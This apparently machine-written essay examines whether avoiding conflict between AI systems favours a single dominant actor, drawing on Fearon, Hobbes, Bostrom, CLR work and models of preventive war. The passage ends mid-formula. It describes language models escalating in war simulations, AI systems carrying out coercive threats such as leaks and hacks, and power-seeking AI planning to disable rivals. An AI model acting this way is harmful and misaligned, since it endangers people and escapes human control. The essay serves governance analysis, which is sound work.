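# Does giving priority to avoiding conflict between AI systems favour a single dominant power?

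## What are conflict between AI systems, a dominant actor and concentrated power?

Powerful AI systems, or the states and companies that use them, may come into conflict, and some researchers count destructive conflict of this kind among the worst risks of advanced AI. If they are right, that is one reason to favour a world with a single dominant actor, which would have no equal to fight. Whether someone who gives priority to avoiding conflict should therefore favour concentrating power depends a good deal on what "conflict" and "power" mean.

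### Three senses of conflict

In the narrowest sense, conflict between AI systems means destructive war. This could be a conventional war in which machines give advice or orders, or a "flash war", an exchange between automated systems that ends before people can intervene. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes Palantir software that uses a language model to support decisions in battle. It also describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who put language models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options open. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

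Conflict can also mean carrying out a threat after the target refuses a demand. For example, an AI system might publish private information it gathered through surveillance, or hack a rival system and cut off its resources. Carrying out the threat is wasteful because it harms the target, takes effort and invites retaliation, without getting the threatener what it demanded. If the target gives in, the threat need not be carried out, so successful extortion can be deeply unjust without being conflict in this sense.

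Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" much more broadly, for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. A mixed-motive setting is one where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash, as a buyer's and a seller's do. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Suppose two fleets share a lake. Each would earn 3 a year if both held back, but each earns only 1 if both fish as hard as they can and the stock collapses. Both would be better off with restraint, so the collapse is off the frontier and counts as conflict, even though neither fleet attacked the other.

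This definition covers lawsuits, exhausted commons and races to weaken regulation, as well as wars. It excludes contests in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because no other outcome would be better for both. It also excludes miscoordination, where agents with exactly the same goal fail to coordinate their actions. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on problems like the lake, involving a fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54 percent of cases, as Hammond and colleagues report. Newer models may well do better.

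A world can have a lot of conflict in this broad sense without coming close to catastrophe. A dominant actor might stop wars between weaker ones, but it is much less clear that it would prevent every lake from being ruined. People who call AI conflict one of the worst risks mostly have wars and executed threats in mind. From here on, "conflict" means a costly interaction of that kind, which leaves the parties worse off than an agreement open to them would have.

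### Why capable and well-aligned agents may still fight

An AI system is usually called aligned if it tries to do what its user wants, whether that user is a person or a group. Alignment deals with conflict between a system and its user, but does not by itself resolve conflict between users. Two AI systems that are perfectly loyal to hostile governments would still be in conflict with each other. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat conflict as a separate problem that work on alignment will not necessarily solve.

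Greater capability will not necessarily reduce conflict between AI systems either. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't predict the same for conflict, because it comes from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may even produce worse outcomes. They observe that adults can keep children from fighting and still fight among themselves.

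A more hopeful view is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for this view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human capabilities.) If the hypothesis is true, AI systems may largely avoid conflict even if little is done to prevent it.

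*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) describes how AI systems could fail to avoid conflict. Systems might become able to do great damage before they become able to avoid it. Early in a fast transition, the tools that make cooperation possible, such as letting a rival inspect one's own workings, may be too risky to adopt. Proving to a rival what one will do may also be computationally hard, even for a very capable system. And some systems might prefer war to every deal on offer because they are spiteful or risk-loving.

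They give reasons why loyal systems might still fight in ways their overseers would reject on reflection. Early on, humans could lock in a design that handles bargaining badly. Systems could unintentionally distort their overseers' preferences. Or a catastrophe could leave the overseers unable to correct a loyal system that had misunderstood them. These possibilities do not establish how likely or how large such conflicts would be, and the Center on Long-Term Risk expects the real disagreements to be about those questions.

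### Fearon's bargaining range

Conflict between intelligent participants is puzzling if all of them would rather have avoided it. A sequel, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war. The standard treatment is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995), which is about states.

Take two sides, A and B, who dispute a prize worth 1. It could be a territory, or control of some large stock of computing power. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.5, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth

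0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4

to A, and the same to B. A should accept any share above 0.4. B should accept any split that leaves B more than 0.4, which means any split that gives A less than 0.6. So both sides prefer every split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting.

More generally, let A win with probability p, and let war cost the two sides c_A and c_B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer a peaceful share x for A to war whenever

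p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so a deal is possible because war is costly. A change in relative strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win with probability 0.8, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. At 0.95, B would rather give up the whole prize than fight, because its expected payoff from war is negative. In this model, the balance of power affects how the prize is divided, but a peaceful deal is possible even when power is equal.

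Fearon's result depends on three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, neither side enjoys gambling, and the prize can be finely divided. Even when the prize can't be divided, as with a throne, the parties can pay compensation or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. But the loser of a lottery may fight anyway, and Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem, a situation in which a deal better than war exists but one side has no reason to trust the other to keep it later.

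### Why bargaining fails

If a range of acceptable deals always exists, something must keep rational sides from settling on one. Fearon finds two convincing explanations. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and determination, and has reasons to misrepresent it.

Suppose that A does not know whether B would lose 0.1 or 0.4 in a war, and considers them equally likely. A determined B, which would lose 0.1, will accept demands of up to 0.6, while a reluctant B, which would lose 0.4, will accept up to 0.9. If A demands 0.6, it is certain to get 0.6. If A demands 0.9, it has an equal chance of getting 0.9 or a war worth 0.4 to A, for an average of 0.65. A therefore does better on average by demanding 0.9, despite the 50 percent risk of war. Asking B would not help, because a reluctant B would also claim to be determined.

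Fearon finds the same pattern in July 1914. Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing. Secretary of State Jagow predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilizing troops, but this works largely because it creates a real risk of war. Concealment can do as much harm as bluffing. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

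Commitment problems can cause war even when nobody hides anything. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if A strikes first and 0.3 if B does, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. A then needs a share of at least 0.6 to refrain from attacking, and so does B. Those shares add up to 1.2, more than the whole prize, so no division is stable, although an even split would suit both better than a war. Shifting power creates a similar problem, because a side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to today's terms.

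Both explanations apply to AI, but it is unclear whether AI makes these failures more or less common. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that they are especially likely between AI and humans, because people find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to interpret its workings, and because machines and people analyse information differently. This last difference matters less when both sides are similar AI systems. Hammond and colleagues think that AI agents may gain new ways to inspect one another and to make binding promises, which would address the causes of both failures, though they concede that much of this work is still theoretical.

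The model describes what has to go wrong before rational sides fight, but it also has a limit, which is that it can't be used to calculate how often that will happen. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is almost like explaining why a coin landed heads.

The gunslingers lack an effective sheriff. Political scientists call this condition "anarchy", the absence of any authority able to police agreements. The distribution of power matters here because a sufficiently strong actor might serve as the sheriff.

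### Unipolar, multipolar, singleton

In a unipolar outcome, one actor (a state, company, group or AI system) is far stronger than every other. This is the dominant actor. Political scientists often call it a "hegemon", though some reserve that word for a state that can control how others behave, which even the strongest state may not be able to do. In a multipolar outcome, two or more actors can resist one another. International relations scholars usually call a system with two great powers "bipolar", as in the Cold War, and use "multipolar" only for three or more.

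A singleton has more control than a unipolar outcome requires. The philosopher Bostrom introduced the term in *What Is a Singleton?* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent external and internal threats to its supremacy. The United States was the only superpower of the 1990s, but it had far less control than that. A singleton may be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and argues that a good one would solve some basic coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve.

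Power is concentrated when so few actors hold it that others can no longer check or remove them. This differs from polarity, which describes how strong actors are relative to one another. An elected world federation would be a singleton, but its citizens could still vote its officials out. Two rival dictatorships would make a bipolar world in which neither population could remove its ruler. An argument for a unipolar outcome is therefore not necessarily an argument for concentrated power, although an actor that nobody outside can resist is already free of one kind of check.

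### Counting systems and counting controllers

The phrase "a single dominant AI" also does not distinguish the number of AI systems from the number of parties who control them. There could be one system or many, and in either case control could be held by one party or several.

| | One controller | Many controllers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One AI system** | A government runs a single system that directs all its armed forces | Developers who would otherwise build rival systems build one joint system and have to agree on its instructions |
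| **Many AI systems** | A company runs its warehouses with thousands of separate agents | Rival states each run military systems of their own |

The number of systems is slippery in any case. Software copies easily, and a developer can run one model as millions of instances.

As long as the systems do what their controllers want, conflict depends on the number of controllers. Agents that share a goal can still fail badly. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. The specialized models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. But the two models' goals did not conflict, and a single owner could have fixed the problem by picking one rule for both. A jointly owned system removes the rivalry between machines, but its owners' interests still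 diverge, so they will argue about what it should do. That argument may be much safer than an arms race, since no owner has a separate system to send against the others.

If the systems pursue goals of their own, one company's agents could fight each other. The risk of conflict then depends on the number of agents with separate aims rather than the number of controllers.

"Centralization" can mean fewer AI systems, fewer parties controlling them, or both. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer parties control the systems, and merging rival systems into one does not necessarily have that effect.

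### Who gives conflict priority, and why

The Center on Long-Term Risk prioritises conflict because it wants to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Malice or accident could also cause such suffering, but the Center regards the s-risks that arise from conflict as among the most important, tractable and neglected. It is particularly worried about threats. A threatener gains leverage by targeting whatever its victim cares about, so someone could coerce an actor that wants to prevent suffering by threatening to create it. With advanced technology, carrying out such a threat could cause a great deal of suffering.

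How much priority to give conflict between AIs depends largely on ethics and on guesses about likelihood. Someone who gives suffering less weight relative to other losses, or who thinks a disaster caused by an AI indifferent to humanity is far more likely than a war between AIs, could accept the whole argument and still make conflict a lower priority. In their 2022 posts for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni assume, without arguing for it, that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are high enough to deserve attention.

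Researchers in the wider field of Cooperative AI have broader reasons, which don't depend on any special view about suffering. They study how AI can help people and machines solve cooperation problems of every size, from depleted fisheries to wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the aim as making self-interested agents better at cooperating without changing their preferences. A selfish negotiator, for example, stays selfish but gets better at finding deals. More cooperation isn't always welcome, and Hammond and colleagues list collusion, such as price-fixing between algorithms, as a failure alongside conflict.

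The two groups share some people and concerns. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, one of the field's founding agendas, is partly motivated by concern about large-scale conflict between AGIs. Jesse Clifton wrote the Center's own agenda and contributed to the survey by Hammond and colleagues. In the agenda, he wrote that a single dominant actor looks preferable at first sight, but he doubted that the matter was so simple.

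## Why would avoiding conflict seem to favour a single dominant actor?

### Hobbes's sovereign

The case for a single dominant actor is much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common ruler end up at war with one another, and that the way to avoid this is for everyone to hand their power to a single authority.

His argument starts from equality. Some people are stronger than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest by plotting or joining forces. Since everyone has some hope of winning, two people who want the same thing will both try to get it. Someone who plants a field has to expect a group to come and take it, and that group then has to fear the next one. The sensible precaution is to strike first and keep subduing others until nobody left could be a threat. Even people who would be content with what they have must do this, because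 some of their neighbours enjoy conquest, and a person who only defends would not last long.

Hobbes thinks people fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. Safety is the most troubling of these motives, because it can make two people fight who would both rather be left alone, like Fearon's gunslingers. For Hobbes, war also includes any period when people know that others are ready to fight, even if no battle takes place. Such a period does harm even without fighting, because nobody farms or builds when someone else may take the proceeds.

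Promises don't help much, Hobbes argues, because covenants "are but words" without force to back them. People have reason to give up their claim to everything if others will do the same, but anyone who does so alone is left open to attack.

This is a commitment problem, and an enforcer could solve it. In the gunslinger example, whoever shoots first wins with probability 0.7, and fighting reduces each gunslinger's payoff by 0.1. Shooting first is therefore worth 0.6, while an even split of the prize is worth only 0.5. If a sheriff reliably imposed a penalty of 0.2 on whoever shot first, shooting first would be worth 0.4, and both would prefer to keep the peace. Any penalty above 0.1 would be enough.

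Hobbes doubts that an alliance could do the sheriff's job. A small group gives little security, because a few extra fighters on the other side can be enough to defeat it. In a large group where everyone follows their own judgement, people get in each other's way. And allies who unite against one enemy fall out once they have beaten it. He concludes that everyone must submit permanently to one supreme authority, which may be a single person or an assembly that decides by vote. John Locke later objected that a ruler whom nobody can resist may be more dangerous than the neighbours he restrains.

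Hobbes argues that people can't live together without a ruler to keep the peace, as ants and bees do, because people have separate interests and only their promises hold them together. Ants don't compete for honour, and what is good for one ant is good for the nest. Some groups of AI systems might be more like the ants, such as copies of one model that all pursue exactly the same goal. AI systems that serve rival governments would be more like the people Hobbes describes.

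### From kings to AI powers

Hobbes thought that kings suffer less from the lack of a common ruler than ordinary people do. He describes kings as standing "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But their subjects can work safely behind these defences, so the misery of individuals living without a ruler does not follow. Anyone who uses his argument to support a single dominant global power has to explain why states or companies with advanced AI would be worse off than his kings.

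Avoiding conflict may seem to favour a single dominant actor because AI could make states easier to destroy. Individuals in Hobbes's state of nature are in constant danger because anyone can kill anyone, while a kingdom can lose several wars and survive. If AI let a weak state do fatal damage to a strong one, strong states would be about as exposed as Hobbes's individuals. Another possible reason is that the stakes would be higher, as *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) suggests that the losses from failed bargaining may increase massively with the parties' capabilities.

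The Center on Long-Term Risk began posting this agenda online in December 2019 and published it in January 2020. It is about "cooperation failures" between actors who have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton uses the term to cover social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods, as well as destructive conflict and coercion.

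He discusses dominance briefly in section 2.1. He writes that a unipolar outcome is "prima facie preferable" to one in which power is more widely spread, for someone who wants to reduce cooperation failures. Conflict becomes less likely as a single dominant actor becomes more likely, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". But he adds that the analysis is "likely not so simple", given what international relations scholars have written about the safety of different distributions of power.

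Clifton's preference for a unipolar outcome is provisional, and he doesn't recommend a policy in this passage. He asks which distributions of power carry the least risk of catastrophic cooperation failures, and whether AI capabilities will advance in sudden jumps, which might make a unipolar outcome more likely. He also asks how anyone could promote a more unipolar or multipolar world, if there were good reason to, without severe side effects such as an arms race. The preference is based only on how often cooperation fails in each outcome, and it doesn't account for what happens while one actor is still becoming dominant.

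### How dominance could prevent bargaining failures

In Fearon's model a peaceful deal is available at any balance of power, so dominance can only help by making bargaining less likely to break down. A dominant actor could keep the peace by punishing weaker parties that attack each other. Political scientists have a related idea about states, hegemonic stability theory, in which a leading power keeps order among the rest.

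Dominance could also make private information matter less. In the earlier example, A does not know whether war would do B damage worth 0.1 or 0.4 of the prize. When the two sides are equally strong, A does best by demanding 0.9 of the prize, even though this carries a 50 percent risk of war. If A's probability of winning rises to 0.95, B can expect at most 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 from fighting. B would do better to give up the whole prize, so A can demand all of it with no risk of war.

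A dominant actor might also avoid commitment races, a danger Clifton describes, because it has no equal to race against. Clifton illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Crashing is much worse for both than swerving. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver has not already done so. Both therefore have a reason to do it as early as possible, and if they do it at the same moment they crash. AI systems, or the people who oversee them, might similarly rush to commit themselves to carrying out threats. Clifton wants to find ways to curtail such races but does not propose dominance as a solution.

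### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Unlike a dominant actor, which may still face challengers, a singleton would have none. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could end arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war and could cause extinction when they do. It could prevent the kind of race to colonize space that a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts, in which competitors burn up resources that everyone might have shared. It could also change which behaviour is rewarded, so that competition did not push humanity into a future bad for almost everyone.

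Another item on Bostrom's list counts against simply letting the strongest state win. He writes that a singleton could stop one state or elite from gaining a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and using it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. He accepts that a group with such an advantage might itself become a singleton, but he treats this kind of victory as a danger to avoid because a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

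A singleton also doesn't have to be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that guarantees security but is otherwise barely noticeable in daily life. People inside a singleton could pursue very different goals, as they do in a liberal democracy. He would even count a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another, as long as it led the whole world to act in a coordinated way.

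This broad definition of a singleton makes Bostrom's claim easier to defend but less useful as an argument for concentrating power. If a universally enforced moral code can be a singleton, then many states under a treaty that none of them could break might be one too. So even if only a singleton can end arms races for good, that might not require a small group to control the world.

Bostrom also lists disadvantages of a singleton. When a state goes bad, other states can overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its people an example to follow, but a bad singleton would face none of these limits. Creating a singleton by force may also be costly and risky if its opponents are powerful, although he notes that trying to prevent one can be too.

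### Five premises

Hobbes, Clifton and Bostrom each supply part of an argument that none of them makes in full. To conclude that someone who wants to avoid AI conflict should favour a single dominant actor, one needs five premises:

1. Conflict is the overriding risk.
2. One dominant actor means less conflict.
3. An actor can become dominant without the conflict that its dominance is meant to prevent.
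4. No other means of preventing conflict works as well.
5. The harms of dominance do not outweigh the gain.

The following sections test these premises, beginning with whether an actor can become dominant without a war.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) comes closest to claiming that conflict is the overriding risk. In its preface to the agenda, it wrote that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI to help them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Its review of 2025 still described its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems (CLR, 2025). But CLR can hold this view without wanting fewer powers. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* lists designing AI systems to be more cooperative as one of the most promising remedies, and that can be done however many powers there are.

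Hobbes describes two ways of gaining sovereign power, only one of which requires a war. People may agree to submit to someone who will protect them, or a conqueror may spare his defeated enemies on condition that they obey. The conqueror brings peace only after fighting the kind of war his rule is supposed to prevent, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the war is and how many later wars he prevents.

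Other solutions would probably also work as well as a dominant actor. The gunslingers needed a penalty of just over 0.1, so their sheriff needs enough power to punish a murderer, but not enough to control the town. Clifton describes another option, in which no sheriff has to decide who gets what. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, a war would do damage worth 10 to each of them, and a war simulator that both trust gives the first country a 70 percent chance of winning. If they fight, they can expect 60 and 20. If they award the territory on the result of one simulated war, they can expect 70 and 30. The loser would still have to accept the result, so the commitment problem remains, but perhaps something weaker than a dominant actor could solve it. Rival developers might also build a joint system, an option Stefan Torges has examined.

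The claim about harms is closely tied to the claim that conflict overrides every other risk. If it does, there is no need to compare conflict with the risks of dominance, as there would be if it were merely a very bad risk. The way one measures conflict can also hide the harms of dominance.

### How one side can take everything without conflict

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. Suppose two sides can either agree on how to divide 100 units or fight for them, and a fight would lose each side 10 units. This is a mixed-motive setting because the two sides want different divisions but both want to avoid the losses from a fight. If they fight and A wins, A gets 90 and B gets −10. If B had surrendered instead, A would have got 100 and B 0. Both would have been better off, so the fight is off the frontier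 and counts as conflict.

An even split is on the frontier because neither side can get more without the other getting less. A split of 100 to 0 is on the frontier for the same reason, since giving B anything means taking it from A. By this definition, an outcome in which one side takes everything is free of conflict.

Now suppose A and B are like Hobbes's kings. They share the 100 units equally and never fight, but each spends 5 on forts, so each ends up with 45. Both would be better off if neither built forts, so this outcome counts as conflict. Someone who cared only about avoiding conflict would have to prefer the 100-to-0 split, even though it leaves B with nothing instead of 45 units.

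The narrower definition of conflict, which covers only wars and executed threats, avoids this ranking because two kings who only build forts have not fought. But it still treats a 100-to-0 split as no worse than an even split if B surrenders without a fight, since neither involves conflict. B would surrender everything only if it were very weak, because at equal strength it could expect 40 from fighting. The 100-to-0 split is therefore most likely when one actor is dominant, and someone who counts only wars would see nothing wrong with it.

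Hammond and colleagues do not claim that every outcome on the frontier is good. They say their survey almost entirely neglects the benefits of having many AI agents, including "greater decentralisation and democratisation of AI technologies". They also worry that AI agents could leave common resources accessible only to a few powerful actors.

One could add a rule for choosing between points on the frontier, and Hammond and colleagues mention a large literature on such rules. The best known is the bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each could expect without a deal. If A and B are equally strong, each expects 40 from a fight, so A's share x should maximize (x − 40)(60 − x), which gives each side 50. If A would win with probability 0.95, A expects 85 from a fight and B expects −5, so x should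 maximize (x − 85)(105 − x), which gives A 95 and B 5. Nash's solution rules out the 100-to-0 split here, but it leaves B with only 5 because it starts from what each side could win by force. Someone who objects to the dominance itself needs a standard that does not start from the expected results of a fight.

Who rules is also a separate matter, since an elected assembly and a dictator could divide the 100 units in the same way without any fighting. *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, describes a more extreme possibility. It says a singleton may destroy civilization on coming to power, and there would then be no conflict because nobody would be left to fight.

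### A break-even rule

The alternative is to count abusive rule as a loss of its own and compare it with conflict. Concentrating power is then worthwhile only if

(fall in the probability of conflict) × (loss from conflict) > (rise in the probability of abusive rule) × (loss from abusive rule).

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that concentrating power would cut the probability of a catastrophic conflict from 20 percent to 5 percent, but would raise the probability of abusive rule from 10 percent to 35 percent. Let C be the loss from conflict and R the loss from abusive rule. Without concentration the expected loss is 0.20C + 0.10R, and with it the expected loss is 0.05C + 0.35R. Concentration comes out ahead if

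0.15C > 0.25R,

which means that conflict has to be at least 1.67 times as bad as abusive rule. Someone who thinks conflict is twice as bad should accept the trade, and someone who thinks the two are equally bad should reject it.

The answer is very sensitive to the probabilities, as these further illustrations show:

| Probability of conflict | Probability of abusive rule | How many times as bad conflict must be |
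| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls from 20% to 5% | Rises from 10% to 35% | 1.67 |
| Falls from 20% to 5% | Rises from 10% to 15% | 0.33 |
| Falls from 20% to 15% | Rises from 10% to 35% | 5 |
| Falls from 20% to 19.9% | Rises from 10% to 35% | 250 |

If the dominant actor were subject to good checks, as Bostrom's good singleton would be, concentrating power might make abusive rule only slightly more likely. It would then be worthwhile even if conflict were much less bad than abusive rule.

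But the probability of conflict has to include any war that breaks out while the actor is becoming dominant. If that adds ten percentage points to the risk, concentrating power lowers the probability of conflict only to 15 percent, and it is the better option only if conflict is more than five times as bad as abusive rule.

The answer also depends on what other ways there are to prevent conflict. Suppose a treaty between rivals could cut the risk of conflict to 10 percent without making abusive rule any more likely. Dominance would then cut the risk by only five more points, to 5 percent, and the break-even figure would again be 5. So an advocate of dominance has to compare it with these alternatives, not just with doing nothing.

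The sizes of the two losses are at least as hard to judge as the probabilities. A war might kill billions of people, or it might end quickly. The loss from an abusive regime depends a good deal on how long the regime lasts, and Bostrom thinks that a singleton might be stable forever. The rule also adds up the losses as if they were fixed, although a war against a very strong actor might be less destructive than a war between equals. The rule can't settle whether to concentrate power, but it does show which estimates the disagreement depends on.

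### When conflict has lexical priority

If avoiding conflict has lexical priority, any reduction in the risk of conflict, however small, outweighs any increase in other risks, so there is no need to compare their sizes. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

Under this rule, a fall in the probability of conflict from 20 percent to 19.9 percent would justify a rise in the probability of abusive rule from 10 percent to 35 percent, or even to certainty. Someone who weighed the two risks would accept the rise to 35 percent only if conflict were at least 250 times as bad as abusive rule. The worry that a focus on conflict leads to support for concentrated power is therefore most serious when people treat avoiding conflict as overriding, and it weakens as soon as they allow any trade-off.

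Lexical priority also makes decisions depend on errors in estimating risk. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI war to within a tenth of a percentage point. Two careful forecasters might disagree about whether a dictatorship would lower or raise that probability by 0.1 percentage points, and lexical priority would require one of them to support the dictatorship and the other to oppose it.

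The Center on Long-Term Risk has given reasons to work on conflict, but it has not claimed that avoiding conflict has lexical priority, meaning that even a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh any loss elsewhere. A researcher can spend a whole career on one risk without believing that.

Some people give something close to lexical priority to reducing suffering. Commenting on the Center's preface, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, wrote that the agenda makes sense as a focus for those who think s-risks far outweigh existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. The reviewer expected those who think s-risks are worse, but not overwhelmingly so, to do more good through other safety research.

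Lexical priority for suffering does not imply lexical priority for conflict, because a cruel ruler can also cause vast suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also supported work on s-risks from hatred and sadism. Suppose that 3 percent of catastrophic conflicts and 1 percent of abusive regimes would lead to equally extreme suffering. In the first example above, concentrating power would make such suffering 0.45 percentage points less likely through fewer conflicts (0.15 × 0.03) and 0.25 points more likely through more abusive regimes (0.25 × 0.01). Someone who cared only about extreme suffering should accept that trade. They should refuse it if conflict fell only from 20 percent to 19.9 percent, because the reduction would then be 0.003 points and the increase would still be 0.25.

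## Would the attempt to become dominant itself start a conflict?

An actor that becomes dominant no longer has equals to fight, but it still has them while it is trying to get there. Its rivals may be strong enough to stop it now but expect to be helpless in a few years. That gives them a reason to attack while they still can, even if they would have stayed at peace had the balance of power not changed.

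### Preventive war

A war started to stop a rival from becoming dominant is a preventive war. Such a war can happen even when there is what Fearon calls a bargaining range, a set of settlements that both sides prefer to war, because a settlement that suits both sides today may not last if the balance of power changes.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this leads to war. In a simplified version of his model, two sides divide a prize worth 1 today and again in every later period, and whoever wins a war keeps the prize for good. The declining side wins with probability p1 if it fights now and p2 if it fights later. War costs each side a share c of the prize, and W is the weight that the declining side gives to the whole future relative to today. Fighting now is then worth

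(p1 − c)(1 + W).

In a peaceful deal, the most that the rising side can offer today is the whole prize, worth 1. Later on, it will accept nothing less than it could get by fighting, which is 1 − p2 − c. That leaves at most p2 + c for the declining side in each later period, so the declining side fights now if

(p1 − c)(1 + W) > 1 + W(p2 + c).

Suppose the declining side's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and W is 4. For the declining side, war is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the best possible peace is worth 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. It therefore attacks, even though its rival would give it the entire prize today to prevent a war. If its chance were to fall only to 0.5, the best peace would be worth 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and it would have no reason to attack. It has a reason to attack only if p2 is below 0.275.

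In Powell's own version, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and very patient states fight if the shift in the chance of winning is greater than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 0.25 is enough.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining side's chance of winning a war fell from 0.6 to 0.1 in five steps of 0.1, peace would be worth more to it than war at every step, because the rising side could compensate it each time. A state whose AI improved gradually might therefore overtake its rivals without provoking an attack, as long as it kept sharing the gains. A sudden jump in capability would be much more dangerous.

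Concessions can produce such jumps too. Powell's example is the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where the disputed land was itself a source of military power. Whoever gives up land like this becomes weaker and may have to give up more. Fearon showed that this need not cause a war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but a concession that includes a mountain pass might change it a lot at once. If a state gave in to a demand for its largest stock of AI chips, the balance could shift just as suddenly.

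Knowing more about a rival doesn't necessarily make war less likely. In Powell's account, Britain was unsure about Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and kept making concessions. It went to war after becoming more confident that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy him. Inspections that revealed how close a rival was to dominance might similarly persuade a state that it had to act.

Powell also describes a motive for war that counts in favour of dominance. Deterring an equal costs money every year, so a state may prefer to fight once and stop paying. Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. A standoff between equal AI powers could create the same temptation, so they might have a reason to attack even if none of them sought dominance.

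### Visible and hidden bids

If rivals can see a bid for dominance early enough, they may be able to stop it without a war. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher describes an argument to this effect by his fellow political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They point out that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause a war almost always come from a decision to build new weapons rather than from economic growth. Japan and West Germany grew rapidly in the 1980s, but they didn't build powerful militaries, and the United States never treated them as security threats.

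New weapons take years to build. If a stronger state can watch the work, it can threaten to strike before the weapons are ready, and the other state then has no reason to begin. Debs and Monteiro conclude that preventive war requires uncertainty about what a rival is building. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Iraq had a nuclear programme. A comment under Kocher's post quotes the political scientist David Lake, who objects that there was little uncertainty, since nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. Even if Lake is right, a false belief about a rival's programme was enough to start a war.

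AI projects are probably harder to judge than missile silos. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but not whether its owner is training a customer-service model or a system meant to defeat other countries' armies. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful, but Kocher notes that it would say so whether or not that were true. An AI developer's assurances would be weak evidence for the same reason.

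Becoming dominant peacefully is difficult. Rivals may deter an open attempt, in which case nobody becomes dominant. A secret attempt avoids deterrence but risks a war when rivals find out, and rivals may also attack a harmless project that they mistake for a secret attempt.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The leader in an AI race may itself have reason to attack, to stop anyone from catching up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider the danger that states might go to war either to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to a rival.

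Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled the leader's side of this in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft of about 2023. Their actors are AI systems that seek power on their own account. The first system to become capable enough plans an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the second plans a defence. The first one succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

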